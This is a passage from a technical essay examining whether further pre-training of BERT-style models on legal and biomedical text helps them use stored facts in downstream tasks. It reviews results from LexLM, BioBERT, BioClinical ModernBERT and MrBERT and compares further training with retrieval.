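Standard fine-tuning throws away the output layer that fill-in-the-mask probes rely on. In the notation of *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), f is the encoder, which turns the text x into vectors, g is the vocabulary layer, and h is the layer that replaces it:

pre-training: p(hidden word | x) = softmax(g(f(x)))

fine-tuning: p(label | x) = softmax(h(f(x))).

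Training then adjusts f and h together. Fine-tuning may erase a fact that the model could recall before. Even if the encoder keeps the fact, h has to learn from the labelled examples how to use it.

Discarding g, the masked-word layer, is only a convention. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, kept ModernBERT's masked-word layer and trained the model to answer through it. After fine-tuning, this approach matched or outperformed a classification layer on a range of tasks. Keeping the layer would let a tester measure recall and task performance through the same output.

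A bigger obstacle is that a classifier may not need the stored facts. The hospital model that sorts notes by illness can label a note that says "flu" without any stored fact about what amantadine treats. If twenty of the labelled notes mention amantadine and carry the label "influenza", the model can learn the link from them. A fact stored earlier matters only when neither the note nor the labelled examples supply it.

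Such cases may be rare. If they make up 5% of the test notes, and further training supplies the missing fact for a fifth of them, those facts can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point. So we can't infer how many facts the model learned from the size of its gain on a task.

### LexLM after fine-tuning

Chalkidis and colleagues used six tasks, five of them from LexGLUE, a benchmark for legal language. The table gives micro-F1, an F1 score computed over all the labels together. The last row repeats the average probe scores for comparison.

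| Task | RoBERTa base | LexLM base | RoBERTa large | LexLM large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rights articles allegedly violated | 61.2 | 63.2 | 74.2 | 76.7 |
| Topic of a contract paragraph | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Whether a contract supports a statement | 66.8 | 61.6 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| Subject of a US Supreme Court opinion | 65.0 | 66.9 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| Legal rule missing from an opinion | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 | 78.5 |
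| Topics of an EU law | 33.4 | 34.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Average | 58.4 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| Average probe score (MRR, %) | 33.1 | 70.8 | 41.3 | 77.4 |

(The averages match harmonic means again. Ordinary averages are higher, but the gains are still 0.6 and 1.8 points.)

Two of the tasks closely resemble the probes. One uses contract paragraphs from the same dataset as LegalLAMA's section titles. LexLM base led RoBERTa base by 65 points on the section-title probe, but the gap on the task was only two points. RoBERTa had been poor at supplying a title like "Arbitration", but one pass through the labelled paragraphs taught it most of what the task required.

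In the human-rights task, the model reads the facts of a case and predicts which of ten articles the applicant says the state violated. LexLM base again gained two points, compared with more than 50 on the article-number probe. The model has to work out from the events which right is at issue, which it doesn't have to do when a probe names the right. The classifier also doesn't need to know the article numbers, because it has one output for each article and learns from the labelled cases what each output stands for.

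Chalkidis and colleagues trained every model for just one pass through the labelled data, to see how quickly each would learn. They note that models usually need about five passes, after which the differences between general and legal models shrink. Both base models scored low on EU laws, which suggests that they were far from fully trained. A lead after one pass may therefore mean only that a model learns the task faster.

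#### Different conclusions for base and large models

For the base models, Chalkidis and colleagues conclude that legal knowledge, as measured by word prediction and probes, "does not correlate with downstream performance". LegalBERT, for example, scored well above RoBERTa base on the probes but averaged 55.0 on the tasks, below RoBERTa base. For the large models, they conclude that legal knowledge "fully correlates" with task performance. LexLM ranked first, RoBERTa second and PoL-BERT third on both.

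The second conclusion is weak because it rests on three models, and two random rankings of three models agree one time in six. Across all seven models, the correlation between probe rank and task rank is only about 0.4. PoL-BERT, for example, ranked sixth on the probes and third on the tasks.

The contrast between LexLM's two sizes also depends heavily on one task. LexLM base lost 5.2 points on judging whether a contract supports a statement. On the other five tasks, further training added an average of 1.8 points at both sizes. That is probably a better estimate of the gain from LexLM's training than either 0.6 or the reported averages for the large models alone. Model size still had a far larger effect, with RoBERTa large averaging 13 points more than RoBERTa base.

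### Task gains in studies that did not test facts

The LexLM study is unusual in evaluating models on both probes and other tasks. Four other studies compare models with and without further training on specialist text, but none tests whether the models recall more facts.

Hong, Ajith and colleagues (*The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science*, 2022) fine-tuned 14 models, including BERT and BioBERT, on 12 scientific tasks. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (*BioClinical ModernBERT*, 2025) further trained ModernBERT on 53.5 billion tokens, mostly biomedical papers, with 2.8 billion tokens of clinical text. Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues (*MrBERT*, 2026) made biomedical and legal versions of a new multilingual model. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (*Multilingual BERT Language Model for Medical Tasks*, 2025) used a multilingual version of BERT and much smaller Dutch and Romanian collections.

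| Further-trained model | Task | Without → with further training |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | Finding scientific terms (8 tasks) | 74.8 → 76.3 |
| BioBERT | Labelling relations or sentences (4 tasks) | 82.0 → 84.6 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT base | Chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | 89.5 → 89.9 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT base | Conditions recorded in patient notes | 48.4 → 58.1 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT base | Changes described in chest X-ray reports | 94.0 → 95.1 |
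| BioClinical ModernBERT base | Patients' social history | 53.1 → 58.5 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT base | Personal details in nursing notes | 78.3 → 82.7 |
| MrBERT, biomedical | Finding terms and documents (8 tasks) | 46.2 → 48.6 |
| MrBERT, legal | Classifying and finding documents (7 tasks) | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Multilingual BERT, Dutch hospital notes | Choosing patients for HIV tests | 0.412 → 0.469 |
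| Multilingual BERT, Romanian medical text | Finding medical terms | 73.5 → 76.8 |

The HIV score is a correlation between predictions and labels, where 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors. Most of the others are F1 scores. Nearly every score rose, and some of the gains would be useful in a hospital. But without a test of the facts themselves, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from new facts and how much came from vocabulary and style. Several details suggest that facts weren't the main cause.

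#### Gains outside the training field

BioBERT also beat BERT outside biomedicine. In Hong and colleagues' results, its average lead was 2.7 points on the five biomedical tasks and 1.3 on the other seven. Its second-largest gain was on labelling relations in computer science papers, where it scored 80.1 and BERT scored 75.0. Knowing which gene causes which disease can't help with that task, so BioBERT had probably become better at reading scientific prose, which would also help on the biomedical tasks. BERT-large, which had no extra scientific training, did about as well as BioBERT overall.

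Hong and colleagues also trained their own models on scientific papers. Using 100 times as much text changed the score by less than a point on eight of the 12 tasks. One of their explanations is that fine-tuning can "compensate for missing domain-specific knowledge". But a model they had barely pre-trained was still 20 points behind a fully trained one, even after 15 times as many passes of fine-tuning through the labelled data.

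#### Tasks that need few medical facts

In the personal-details task, BioClinical ModernBERT has to find names, dates and phone numbers in nursing notes. Further training added 4.4 points, but knowing facts about drugs or diseases would not help a model recognise a phone number. Sounack and colleagues attribute their good results on this task to training on notes that contain realistic invented names instead of the placeholders found in the standard hospital collection.

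The two largest gains, on patients' conditions and social history, may have come partly from training on many of the test notes, though without their labels. The notes for these tasks come from two collections, MIMIC-III and MTSamples, that were also part of the training text.

Sounack and colleagues use one task, ChemProt, as a substitute for a knowledge test. They trained their models first on papers and clinical text together and then on clinical text alone, and used ChemProt to check whether the models kept their biomedical knowledge through the second stage. They conclude that the models did, because the base model's score fell only from 90.2 to 89.9 and the large model's rose from 90.5 to 90.8. But the original base and large ModernBERT models had scored 89.5 and 90.2 without any of this training. ChemProt is too insensitive to show whether the knowledge was kept, because if learning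 from 50 billion tokens of biomedical text raises the score by less than a point, forgetting it all might lower the score by less than a point too.

#### A gain that may come from Spanish

About 90% of the biomedical MrBERT's average gain comes from a single task, finding Spanish medical abstracts, where the score rose from 34.2 to 51.0. Tamayo and colleagues' Spanish version of the model, which had no biomedical training, scored 53.5. Practice with Spanish may therefore explain the gain just as well as medical knowledge does. On the English biomedical tasks, the average fell from 25.1 to 24.7.

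The legal version improved by just 0.15 points after ten passes through nine billion tokens. It gained 0.7 points on the English tasks and lost two points on finding Spanish legal documents.

#### A single case of possible fact use

The study of HIV screening comes closest to showing a model using a medical fact. Luo and colleagues trained one model on 64 million tokens of Dutch hospital notes and another on a similar amount of medical Wikipedia articles and medicines-agency documents. The second model scored 0.437, so the notes helped more. The researchers then estimated which words had most influenced each model for one patient whom only the notes-trained model had correctly picked for testing. That model relied on "HBV" (hepatitis B) and "lues", an old name for syphilis. Both are on the guideline's list of reasons to offer an HIV test.

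The model may have learned that these infections are associated with HIV from further training or from fine-tuning, which used more than 1,600 labelled notes. If it learned this from fine-tuning, further training might have contributed only a better representation of a rare word like "lues". The researchers also chose the case because the model got it right. They could have checked for the fact directly by probing both models, before fine-tuning, with a Dutch version of "Patients with lues should be tested for ___".

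### How to test whether a model uses its facts

The two-set design for testing recall can also test whether models use the facts in other tasks. After the swap, one copy of the model has been trained on text that states set A's facts and the other on text that states set B's. The tester fine-tunes both copies on the same labelled notes, none of which mention the drugs in either set, then tests them on notes that mention those drugs but not the illnesses they treat. If each copy does better on the notes that depend on the facts it was trained on, the models are using facts from that training text, because a general improvement in processing medical text would help on both groups of notes.

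Another approach is to supply the missing facts and see whether the model does better. Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026), in *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, did this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a next-word model hundreds of times the size of BERT. They trained it on 18 million tokens of documentation for one Hitachi software product, mixed with general Japanese text, and then on about 12,000 questions and answers generated from the manuals. The test consisted of ten customer questions that the service desk had been unable to answer. The researchers divided answering into three steps:

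1. Eliciting, or recalling the relevant facts.
2. Reasoning from those facts to a conclusion.
3. Composing a full answer.

The model first answered each question without help, then with the relevant manual passages, and then with the conclusions already worked out. If the passages improve its answers, it had trouble recalling the facts. If the conclusions improve them further, it had trouble reasoning. If the answers are still poor with the conclusions, it had trouble composing them.

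After three passes through the manuals, the further-trained model did as well on the questions alone as the original model did when also given the passages. Tsunokake and colleagues conclude that training had solved the recall problem. But only 39% of the further-trained model's answers were satisfactory. Supplying the conclusions raised that share considerably but not to 100%, so the model also had trouble with both later steps. GPT-4o, given the same conclusions, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

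The study is small, and its recall result doesn't isolate the effect of training on the manuals, because training on questions and answers followed. It also doesn't measure how much a masked model would store. But its method would suit a masked classifier. A tester could add the sentence "Amantadine treats influenza" to the relevant notes during both fine-tuning and testing. If that doesn't improve the classifier, storing the fact in its weights is unlikely to help either.

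### Looking facts up instead

Adding the fact to the input is also a practical alternative to storing it in the model. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages at run time and gives them to the model with the question. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared retrieval with further training in next-word models and found that retrieval did better on both familiar and entirely new facts. They suggest that models might learn new facts better from many wordings, which fits the experiments with invented biographies.

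Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three next-word models on events from 2024, which happened after the models' training had ended. Each four-option question required combining several facts. Mistral-7B got 27.6% right at first, 32.0% after further training on articles about the events, and 65.4% with retrieval. These results may understate what further training can do, because Yang and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights.

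Retrieval is usually the better choice when facts are rare or change often, or when a user needs to check the source. It works less well when the question gives the search program little information to work with. That may be why it did worse on the Hitachi questions, where an expert judged 10 of 20 answers from the further-trained model useful, compared with 7 from the original model with retrieval. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.
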